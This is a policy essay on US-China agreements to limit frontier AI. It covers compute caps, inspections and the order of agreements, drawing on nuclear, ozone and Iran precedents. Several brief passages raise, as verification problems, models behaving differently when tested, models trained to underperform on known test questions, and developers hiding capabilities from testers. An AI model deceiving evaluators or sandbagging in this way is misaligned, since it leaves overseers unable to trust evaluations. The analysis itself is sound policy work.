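Those who prefer narrow deals reply that a partial limit is better than none, which is true if the displaced effort does less harm than the limit prevents. Suppose a limit prevents 10 units of expected harm, but half the effort moves elsewhere. If that half causes 3 units of harm in its new use, the limit still prevents 7 on net. If it causes 12.5, the world is worse off. The move to missiles with multiple warheads in the 1970s may have come close to the second case, because the new weapons gave each side more reason to strike first.

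Signing a narrow agreement can also reduce the pressure for a full one, which affects whether signing is worthwhile. Suppose a full agreement is worth 100, a narrow one is worth 40, and the full one has a 50% chance if governments hold out for it. Holding out is then worth 50 on average. If signing the narrow agreement cuts the chance of the full one to 20%, signing is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52, slightly more than holding out. But if the full agreement had only a 10% chance, holding out would be worth just 10, so the narrow agreement would be better even if it eliminated that chance. The biological convention was probably close to this last case, while the launcher limits of 1972 are harder to judge.

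Some of the gaps would be easier to close later if the first agreement gave inspectors broad access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to laboratories and data centres could enforce a wide range of limits, beginning with one against runaway self-improvement (an "intelligence explosion"). Inspectors tied to particular sites are less effective. Under the Agreed Framework, those at Yongbyon could not look for centrifuges elsewhere.

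Advocates of narrow deals can also leave some harms to domestic law. China already requires companies to register and test models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that China's rules, the world's most extensive, have not dramatically slowed innovation. Domestic law works best where the harm and the people responsible are in the same country, and where the government has its own reasons to act. Job loss largely meets these conditions, since a government can raise taxes and use them to retrain and support its own workers without waiting for China or the United States, though a poor country may lack the money.

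National law deals less well with concentration of power. Competition law can restrain a company, but it is a weak check on a government that wants the power for itself. If a government restricted its own army's use of AI, its rival would remain free to use it. If someone used a model released abroad to attack a country's hospitals, that country could prosecute the attacker only if it could find and arrest him.

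## Whether one AI capability can be defined and verified alone

A single-capability agreement has to describe the capability in terms that both sides can check. In the Iran talks, the parties disagreed about how much enrichment to allow, but they agreed on what enrichment was. Inspectors can visit a plant and measure how far its uranium has been enriched. AI developers, by contrast, train one general-purpose model, and the training that improves its programming also makes it better at finding security flaws and running machine-learning experiments. The main technical objection to a single-capability agreement is that nobody can inspect or shut down one of these abilities without affecting the others.

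### How AI training differs from enrichment

Enrichment is also hard to classify, since the same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered an explanation of why governments could inspect it anyway. They rate technologies on two properties: distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) repeats their comparison of missiles with biology. Missiles in fixed silos are large and fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

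Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but they have few uses beyond bombs and power stations. Inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's army or its other industries, so governments could let them look closely. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI's military and civilian uses to be hard to tell apart too, but expect AI to be much more widely used. A military model may look the same as a civilian one, and checking it would mean examining software that armies, spies and companies all rely on. Of the 24 weapons technologies they studied, five were both hard to distinguish from civilian versions and widely used, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. The only arms-control agreement on any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

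Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so the two governments could limit missile launchers without inspectors. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

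Governments could make some AI facilities easier to tell apart. AI Frontiers suggests converting certain data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. This would separate training from use, but not a model's knowledge of biology from its skill at programming.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about the extreme case, superintelligence. They argue that states could verify a ban on building it because such a project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. This might be true of a government project with its own staff and data centres, but it is less true of today's leading companies, which sell their models to the public and also use them in their own research.

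### Limits on measured capability

An agreement could limit one capability by testing each model and forbidding any that performs too well at the dangerous task. Companies already set separate thresholds for different dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind has similar categories. OpenAI rates a model "high" on self-improvement when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

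These thresholds suggest that testers can measure capabilities separately, but not that developers can limit them separately. When a model crosses OpenAI's biological threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain questions and protecting it from theft, but the model still has the biological knowledge. If a treaty banned every model that crossed a threshold for AI research, developers would also have to give up those models' uses in medicine and law.

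Test results can also be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for those protections, but it could no longer rule that out. A company can choose to be cautious, but two rival governments would have to agree in advance on what they would have to do after an uncertain result.

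Part of the uncertainty is statistical. Suppose a treaty bans any model that can solve more than 50% of a certain kind of research task, and a model solves 48 out of 100. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model's true rate could easily be above the limit. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 tasks, which would be very expensive if each one involved weeks of research.

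Companies can also change their own thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risk categories, and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Governments would need a way to update a treaty's tests as models improved, and each would suspect the other of seeking changes to favour its own companies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods considers how one state might certify tests of another's models. The tests could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. Both states would approve the code, and the developer would have to show that the model under test was identical to the one in use. This would prevent a developer from submitting a weaker model, but it would not show whether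 the test was sound. Models may also behave differently when being tested.

The governments would have to decide who could see the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. If one government kept them secret, the other could not check that the test was fair. Some questions about biological weapons would be dangerous to share at all.

The most serious problem is that testers can find a capability only after a model is at least partly trained, and by then someone may have copied or stolen the model.

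### A limit on computing power: the MIRI draft

The alternative is to limit what goes into training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty of this kind for MIRI. The draft's one purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft's main numerical limits are below. It measures other chips in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

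| Activity | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ computing operations |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | Anything above 10²² operations |
| Keeping chips outside declared sites | Banned for clusters larger than 16 H100s |
| Declaring larger clusters and moving them to monitored sites | Within 120 days |
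| Moving AI chips between sites | 14 days' notice and approval |

The thresholds for training and for chips work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. People with unmonitored chips could therefore train small models, but training a banned one would be impractical.

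Computing power is much easier to count than capability, and large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. They expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, so enforcing the limit of 16 H100s would depend heavily on sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police.

A limit on computing power restricts every capability at once. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models, but training a better tutor or translator on that scale would require an exemption. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless the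 United States or China vetoed them.

The limit also does not account for improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling inspectors. A single invention can also save years. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

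For this reason the draft also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. If these restrictions slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, the four years would become about eleven.

Inspectors would check the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organisations that might be breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and one of them could work on a better training method without using enough electricity for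 anyone to notice.

The draft still covers a single issue by the test Koremenos and colleagues suggest, because the chip tracking and research restrictions exist only to enforce the ban. But these measures would bring in some subjects that advocates of narrow talks want to leave out. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so the treaty would need an arrangement with Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the nonproliferation treaty. Members would also refuse to sell AI chips to nonmembers, which would make the treaty partly a trade agreement.

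A ban on automated AI research might not require all of this, because it would not try to stop every advance in AI, but in one respect it would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than they can tell what an existing model is doing. Training by 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so slow cables can limit a data centre to running models. But a model designing an AI experiment could run on the same chips and cables as a model answering customers' questions. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. If Amodei was right in September 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its own development, their view no longer holds.

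### Inspecting the research itself

Inspectors could instead watch how a laboratory works. AI Frontiers proposes giving them read-only access to code, internal messages and records of chip use, and letting them work alongside employees. To limit automated research, they would examine the jobs using the most computing power, restrict how long AI agents could work on their own, and make sure that no AI system started a training run or approved a release. Negotiators could write such rules into a treaty, and they would interfere with ordinary products much less than a cap on computing power would. But to check this one activity, inspectors would have to see almost everything the company does.

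Other methods might eventually reduce the need for access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists human audits alongside software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports how developers use it, and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues thought that chips that could report reliably despite tampering by a capable government were probably two to five years away. Until then, foreign inspectors would need to enter the buildings.

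*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors' access is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must learn enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they endanger the country they inspect. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

Their model begins with an agreement that has no inspectors, where one state watches another using only spies, satellites and similar means. The agreement can hold only if

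δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects the programme if it has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of keeping the agreement instead of letting it collapse. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished. The cost of trying is k, and δ is how much a state values the next period relative to this one.

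With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 1 and δ = 0.9, the other state needs a 32% chance of detecting the programme in each period if success is worth 50 to the cheater. If success is worth 100, the required chance rises to 88%. At 120, even certain detection is not enough, because the programme might succeed before the other state can respond. Satellites and electricity records might give a 32% chance of detecting a large training run, but they are very unlikely to give an 88% chance of detecting automated research in an ordinary data centre. An agreement to limit such research would therefore need inspectors.

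Governments have sometimes refused inspectors for reasons other than cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it did so because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without them. The powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could monitor reliably.

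Inspectors looking for one forbidden AI activity could also learn how a company trains its models, how quickly its country can assemble computing power and which data centres serve the armed forces. Daley warns that even summary records might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a government could store the records and analyse them later with better AI. The leading country would probably lose more from mutual inspections, because its rival would have more to learn.

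AI Frontiers argues that inspections would do little extra harm because so many secrets leak already. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs in company chat channels, and foreign governments can bribe employees or break into networks. But handing a rival's inspectors a searchable copy of everything is different from losing some secrets to leaks. If spying already revealed that much, the two governments would have less need for inspectors to catch cheating.

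Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country check what inspectors have collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has yet shown that this approach would work for a whole treaty against a hostile government.

Even good monitoring would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. Daley uses the history of the test-ban talks to show how opponents can exploit that doubt. In principle, a country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavern. Opponents of a complete ban stressed the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country caught trying. Critics of an AI treaty could similarly treat every imaginable way of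 cheating as proof that verification is impossible, as some sceptics already believe. Inspectors might then need more access to satisfy the critics, which would increase the fear of spying.

### Which capabilities could be limited alone

The table applies these tests to the five candidates for a first agreement. The entries are rough judgements.

| Capability | Can a treaty define it separately? | Can a rival check compliance without learning much else? |
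|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, if both sides accept the tests | Largely for released models, but not for secret ones |
| Self-replication | Mostly, though developers routinely copy models themselves | Partly, by testing released models |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes, as a rule about who decides | No, but there is little reason to cheat |
| Autonomous cyberattack | As a use, but hardly as a skill | Only after an attack, and often not with certainty |
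| Automated AI research | Yes, as rules for how laboratories work | No |

Help with biological weapons is the capability that comes closest to being definable and verifiable on its own, provided the rule covers only publicly available models. American officials could test a Chinese model by downloading it or opening an account, and Chinese officials could do the same with an American one. Neither country would have to admit inspectors or reveal how its companies train models. For open-weight models, the testers would also have to try removing the safeguards, because users can retrain such a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. Officials could not test models that the other government kept secret, but both governments mainly fear terrorists, who are much more likely to use a public model.

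Testers could check for self-replication by putting a released model in a sealed network and seeing whether it copies itself to another machine. The treaty would have to distinguish self-replication from the copying that companies do whenever they add servers. If the model copied itself in the test, that would not prove it would spread in the real world, but it would give both governments something specific to discuss.

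A rule that humans must decide on nuclear launch is easy to state, but no nuclear power would let a rival inspect its command systems. The rule can work without inspectors only because neither government seems to want AI to make that decision.

A limit on cyber capability is much less promising, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find security flaws. For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. A ban on AI attacks against hospitals, for example, would not require access to anyone's laboratory. But other governments could respond only after the damage, and they might not be able to prove who was responsible.

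Automated AI research is the hardest capability to define and verify alone, although many advocates want to limit it most. Negotiators could define it by listing what AI systems may not do without human approval. Checking compliance would require access to the leading laboratories and a way to count chips, since a company could otherwise obey the rules in its declared buildings and break them elsewhere. The agreement could still cover only one capability, but negotiators would have to decide how much of their companies' and armed forces' work to show a rival.

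Daley considers a weaker agreement that might be easier to accept. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors confirm the declarations, but neither would have to stop training. He thinks this could appeal to both if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent. Monitors would have to find an undeclared run before it finished, because a warning would come too late once a company had trained and copied the model. The agreement would cover training in general, so neither government would learn from it whether the other's existing models were already doing AI research.

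## How the order of agreements affects the outcome

Daley considers declarations of training runs, which would not limit anyone's research. The United States and China could agree on these first and negotiate limits later. Monitors would gain practice, and each government would see whether the other kept a small promise before trusting it with a large one. But a government might be satisfied with the first agreement and so have less reason to sign the second.

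### What a small start can build

Several proposals for the US-China dialogue follow this order. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research could create room to keep AI under human control. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi only had to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, and did not need a formal agreement. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with the AI model Astra, is more detailed. Officials would meet every quarter, agree on terms and measurements, reach narrow understandings, and eventually extend the successful ones to other countries.

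The harder a first agreement is to keep, the more trust each side gains when the other keeps it. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States is reliable, and that a reliable government keeps its promises 95% of the time. If a promise is so easy to keep that even an unreliable government would keep it 80% of the time, China's estimate rises only to 54% when the United States keeps it. If an unreliable government would keep it just 30% of the time, the estimate rises to 76%. Setting up a hotline therefore reveals little about either government's reliability, while declaring training runs for a year might reveal more.

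Experience with inspections is useful even without trust, as Richard Nephew, an American negotiator in the 2013 talks with Iran, argues in an article for the Washington Institute. The IAEA has long experience in Iran and standard procedures for nuclear sites, but inspecting missiles and drones would require a new organisation. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so a first agreement on AI would have to start building one.

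### Whoever is paid first can stop

In the earlier example, a leading state that wanted a research limit and a follower that wanted chips each gained 2 by exchanging them. The exchange can fail if they sign one half at a time. If the chips come first, the follower gains 3 and would then lose 1 by accepting the limit, so it refuses. If the limit comes first, the leader gains 4 and would then lose 2 by releasing the chips, so it keeps them. Both can foresee this, so neither wants to go first.

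One remedy is to exchange the two halves a piece at a time, which diplomats call action for action. With four equal rounds, each side gains 0.5 a round. A follower that takes its chips and skips its part of the limit saves 0.25 once but loses 0.5 in every later round, so it continues to comply. The leader would save 0.5 by cheating, so it complies only if it expects more than one further round. In the last round, neither side has later gains to lose by cheating, and if both expect that round to fail, they have less reason to complete the one before it. Leaving the end date open or making the last exchange simultaneous can reduce this problem.

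Governments can deliver chips in batches and renew a limit each year, but they can't divide a breakthrough in automated research this way, because a laboratory that makes one while the limit is suspended keeps it afterwards.

An expiry date gives a side a reason to keep bargaining after it gets what it wanted. For example, the research limit could lapse after two years unless the leader, which wanted the limit, has relaxed its chip controls. But the follower can demand more as the date approaches, and companies can use the two years to prepare to race once the limit ends.

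Governments can also sign agreements at different times and have them take effect together. In 1992 Russia's parliament approved START, a treaty cutting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, on condition that Ukraine and two other former Soviet republics joined the nonproliferation treaty. Ukraine joined in December 1994, and START took effect the same day, more than three years after its signing. Linking the treaties meant Russia did not have to move first, but it gave Ukraine no protection later. Ukraine had sent all its warheads to Russia by 1996, and in 2014 Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

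### Iran after 2005

Iran's later agreements tested several of these arrangements.

| Agreement | Scope | Order of steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Nuclear work and limited sanctions relief | Six months, with frozen money released in instalments | Both sides extended it until they reached a fuller agreement |
| July 2015 | Nuclear programme and nuclear-related sanctions | Most relief on the day inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
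| June 2026 | War, shipping, Lebanon, reconstruction, sanctions and nuclear work | Oil sales at once, detailed nuclear terms later | Fighting resumed within weeks |

According to Nephew, negotiators in the 2013 Iran talks realised early on that they could not settle everything, even if they discussed only the nuclear programme and sanctions. They feared that spoilers or bad luck would wreck a longer negotiation, so they sought a small deal to allow time for more talks. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and began to dilute or convert its more highly enriched stock. In return, it received an average of $700 million a month of its own oil revenue held abroad, and neither side gave up much before seeing what the other did.

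The same approach had failed in 2005, after Iran's suspension of enrichment. The Paris Agreement of 2004 had left open whether Iran would keep some enrichment under a final deal, whereas the 2013 text accepted this in principle. It therefore dealt with the dispute that had ended the earlier talks, though it left much of the detail for later. The United States also took part in the 2013 talks and could lift its own sanctions.

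Turning the interim deal into the 2015 agreement still took nearly 20 months. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted limits that would last mainly 10 to 15 years. The other governments lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016, on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps. If Iran later broke the agreement, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

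When Trump withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, he objected that it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups, and that important limits would expire. His objections support the view that a narrow agreement can give up leverage too early, since the United States had already eased the sanctions it might have used to bargain over missiles. But when the United States reimposed its sanctions and demanded changes on all these subjects, Iran refused. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about another year, then exceeded them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. If the United States had insisted on missile limits in 2015, there might well have been no agreement at all.

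### The June 2026 memorandum

The next attempt came during a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in June, an interim agreement like the one in 2013 but far broader.

Nephew thinks the memorandum between Iran and the United States covered too many issues. It included commitments on behalf of Lebanon, which was not a party, and wording on the strait that the two sides immediately read differently. The nuclear terms were vague. American officials claimed that Iran had agreed to full inspections, but Nephew finds no such commitment in the text, and Iran denied making one. The sanctions terms were much clearer. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S*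 (2026) reported that Iran could begin exporting oil immediately. On Nephew's reading, the United States even seemed to concede that a final deal would end all American sanctions, giving up some of its bargaining power in advance.

He helped negotiate the successful deal in his comparison, and in 2013 the two countries had not recently fought a war. The memorandum's failure is also stronger evidence against vague wording than against covering several subjects. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that it unravelled over the strait, and an agreement on the strait alone with the same wording could have failed in the same way.

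The replacement agreement Nephew proposes would also cover more than one issue. It would concentrate on reopening the strait and finding out what remains of Iran's nuclear programme, with clearer language and a stricter order of steps. A third party such as Pakistan could hold Iran's restricted oil money and release it monthly as long as ships passed freely. The money would be a side payment made in instalments, so each side would have something to lose every month.

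By 1 December the memorandum was no longer operating, and the two governments had not replaced it. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. World Israel News' *Trump* (2026) says the memorandum lasted about a month and that its 60-day deadline passed long ago. The United States is blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait, where Iran has reported vessels hitting mines. Qatar and Pakistan are still carrying messages between the two sides.

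Mediators between the US and Iran have spent much of the autumn on the order of steps. AP's *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal, but major hurdles remain* (2026) described a proposal to open the Strait of Hormuz, then lift the blockade, and later remove sanctions, but the sides disagreed about who should move first. In October the mediators pressed a plan to pair free passage with an end to the blockade within five days, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-Iran Mediators Press Five-Day Hormuz Plan as Timing Remains Unresolved* (2026). The sides still had not agreed on the order, even though five days is a short time to rely on an opponent's promise and either side could quickly reverse its step.

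The failed memorandum has made both governments less interested in another temporary deal. Trump called it a "waste of time" in November and said he would rather "go right to a contract". Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later. In early December, BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation* reported that Trump no longer sought a deal and wanted a lasting end to the conflict. A first AI agreement could similarly make governments less interested in another if it failed publicly, for example if one government learned of a serious incident from the press instead of the incident channel.

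### The ozone regime

The protection of the ozone layer is the best-known success of a planned sequence of agreements. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research but accepted no binding cuts. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals most responsible for the damage. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996. In 2016 they added another group of chemicals that do little harm to ozone but warm the climate.

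The Montreal Protocol made later steps easier than the first. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change bound every member without new ratification. Members also restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out. The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so no small group would bear the costs alone.

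China and India kept some leverage by staying out of the Montreal Protocol until its richer members offered money. In 1990 those members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol still covered only one environmental problem, but it needed this side payment to become global.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that when governments disagree about how far to cooperate, admitting the keenest first and the others later can produce deeper cooperation than negotiating with everyone at once. In an invented example, two states want to cut a dangerous activity by 8 units and three want to cut it by 5, but all three would accept 8 rather than stay out. A majority vote among all five sets the cut at 5. If the two keen states begin alone, they choose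 8, and the other three later join on those terms. The three can't then weaken the rule if changing it takes four votes.

This works only if outsiders find membership attractive and can't undo what the first members achieve. Both conditions held fairly well for ozone. A few industrial countries made most of the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and outsiders faced trade restrictions. A group of democracies limiting frontier AI would find this harder, because China is only months behind the United States and could overtake a group that slowed down for long. The group's strongest incentive would be access to advanced chips, but some of its members want to keep those from China whether or not it joins.

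### Amodei's three steps

Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, outside evaluators would first get employee-like access to AI companies. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not think the steps have to come strictly in this order, but he considers the evaluators essential for verifying any later commitment on pace. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

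The evaluators would therefore give the United States experience with inspections before a treaty required them. China has no equivalent evaluators. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory. A recent Chinese safety framework lists self-improvement and the deception of evaluators as risks, but it is only guidance. Years of American experience with evaluators would not reveal what Chinese companies were doing.

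In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. He also proposes five principles for US legislation, including mandatory testing and the waiting period that Lifland's group modelled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and may try to pass a bill despite a cool response from the White House. Talks with China could continue in the meantime, since the steps do not have to be taken in order.

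Amodei now describes the international step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres. This order avoids making concessions to China first, because it does not offer chips at all. But if American law slowed American companies before any deal, China would get restraint that it might otherwise have had to make concessions for. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. China would then have little reason to accept a limit unless China itself feared losing control of AI.

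Amodei also seems to want to address subjects in sequence. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes him as hoping that Trump and Xi would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, with a "speed limit" on AI progress as the longer-term aim. Both countries would give up little in a biological agreement, so reaching it would use little leverage. For the same reason, keeping it would be weak evidence that either would honour a speed limit.

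Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, favors a "test, press, and verify" approach to China, which suits a cautious sequence of agreements. Washington could start with a small request, ask for more if China responded, and avoid relying on anything it could not check. The incident channel would be a convenient place to begin because either government could send a practice alert and time the other's reply.

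### Pausing first and negotiating after

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause before negotiations, but the longer the pause lasted, the more leverage the United States would lose. If it is eight months ahead and pauses for three months while China continues at its usual speed, its lead shrinks to about five months.

Two pauses in nuclear testing had different outcomes. From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a large series of tests that it had clearly prepared during the pause, and the United States could not resume atmospheric tests until the following April. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the next to test in the atmosphere, and the partial test ban followed within two months. The United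 States had just completed its own series, so it gave up little by promising this, and Khrushchev already had other reasons to agree to a treaty.

Kennedy's promise was conditional on other countries' restraint, and an American pause on AI research could be too. Washington could pause for 90 days and renew only if China took a matching step that American officials could check. The expiry date would replace one large up-front concession with a series of small ones. It would also keep American companies ready to restart, which could make Beijing doubt that the pause was sincere.

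### How limits would later be relaxed

A state may refuse a limit because it fears the limit will never end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments could decide when to loosen a cap on training compute. The paper's scenario assumes that NATO members and China have signed and some weaker states have not. None of the treaties Finke surveyed set out criteria for when its purpose would be complete. Most of their exit terms cover members that want to leave early.

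According to Finke, a condition for relaxing the cap should track the real risk, be easy to verify, leave governments enough freedom and have some precedent. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might not accept its authority. A period without AI accidents is an unreliable sign of safety, because someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose, and an absence of accidents under the cap would not prove that development without it was safe.

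He recommends postponing the choice. Governments would impose the cap immediately for five years and set up a new organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If they could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build out a large frontier data centre. The notice should give the others time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

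The Vienna Convention postponed both the restrictions and the hard details. Finke would postpone only the details, because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential. His order protects the parties while they negotiate, but because the cap expires by default, it favours whichever state most wants to race. That state could refuse every proposal and wait. If the cap instead continued until all parties agreed to relax it, the most cautious state would have the stronger position, and others might be less willing to sign.

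A fixed cap would also lose much of its effect over five years. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same cap would by then allow the equivalent of about 240 times as much computing power. Finke accepts that a cap alone would not stop progress. The new organisation might have to decide whether to tighten the cap before discussing how to relax it.

### What fast progress does to a slow sequence

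The Montreal Protocol came 30 months after the Vienna Convention. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, developers could match today's results with about a sixteenth of the computing power after 30 months, so a computing threshold that seemed strict in a first agreement would be loose by the second. November 2026 is 30 months after the Geneva talks of May 2024, and the United States and China have not yet begun to negotiate a real limit.

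The voluntary measures now under way would add little time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model in its research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In the group's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. These delays are far shorter than the years governments have usually needed to move from a first agreement to a deeper one.

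Rapid progress can also change what each government wants between the first agreement and the second. A follower that catches up may no longer need the chips it was promised, and a leader that pulls further ahead may no longer want a limit. Either would then have reason to abandon the second agreement, even if both had sincerely intended to reach it.

Governments could shorten the sequence by negotiating the second step alongside the first and agreeing on what would trigger it. For example, they could sign a rule on declared training runs together with a limit on automated research. The limit would take effect when an agreed test showed AI systems completing whole research projects without human help. A conditional limit might be easier to accept before either government knows which country's models will reach that point first. But developers would have an incentive to hide a model's best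 results from the testers, and the two governments would need a reliable test before they signed anything.
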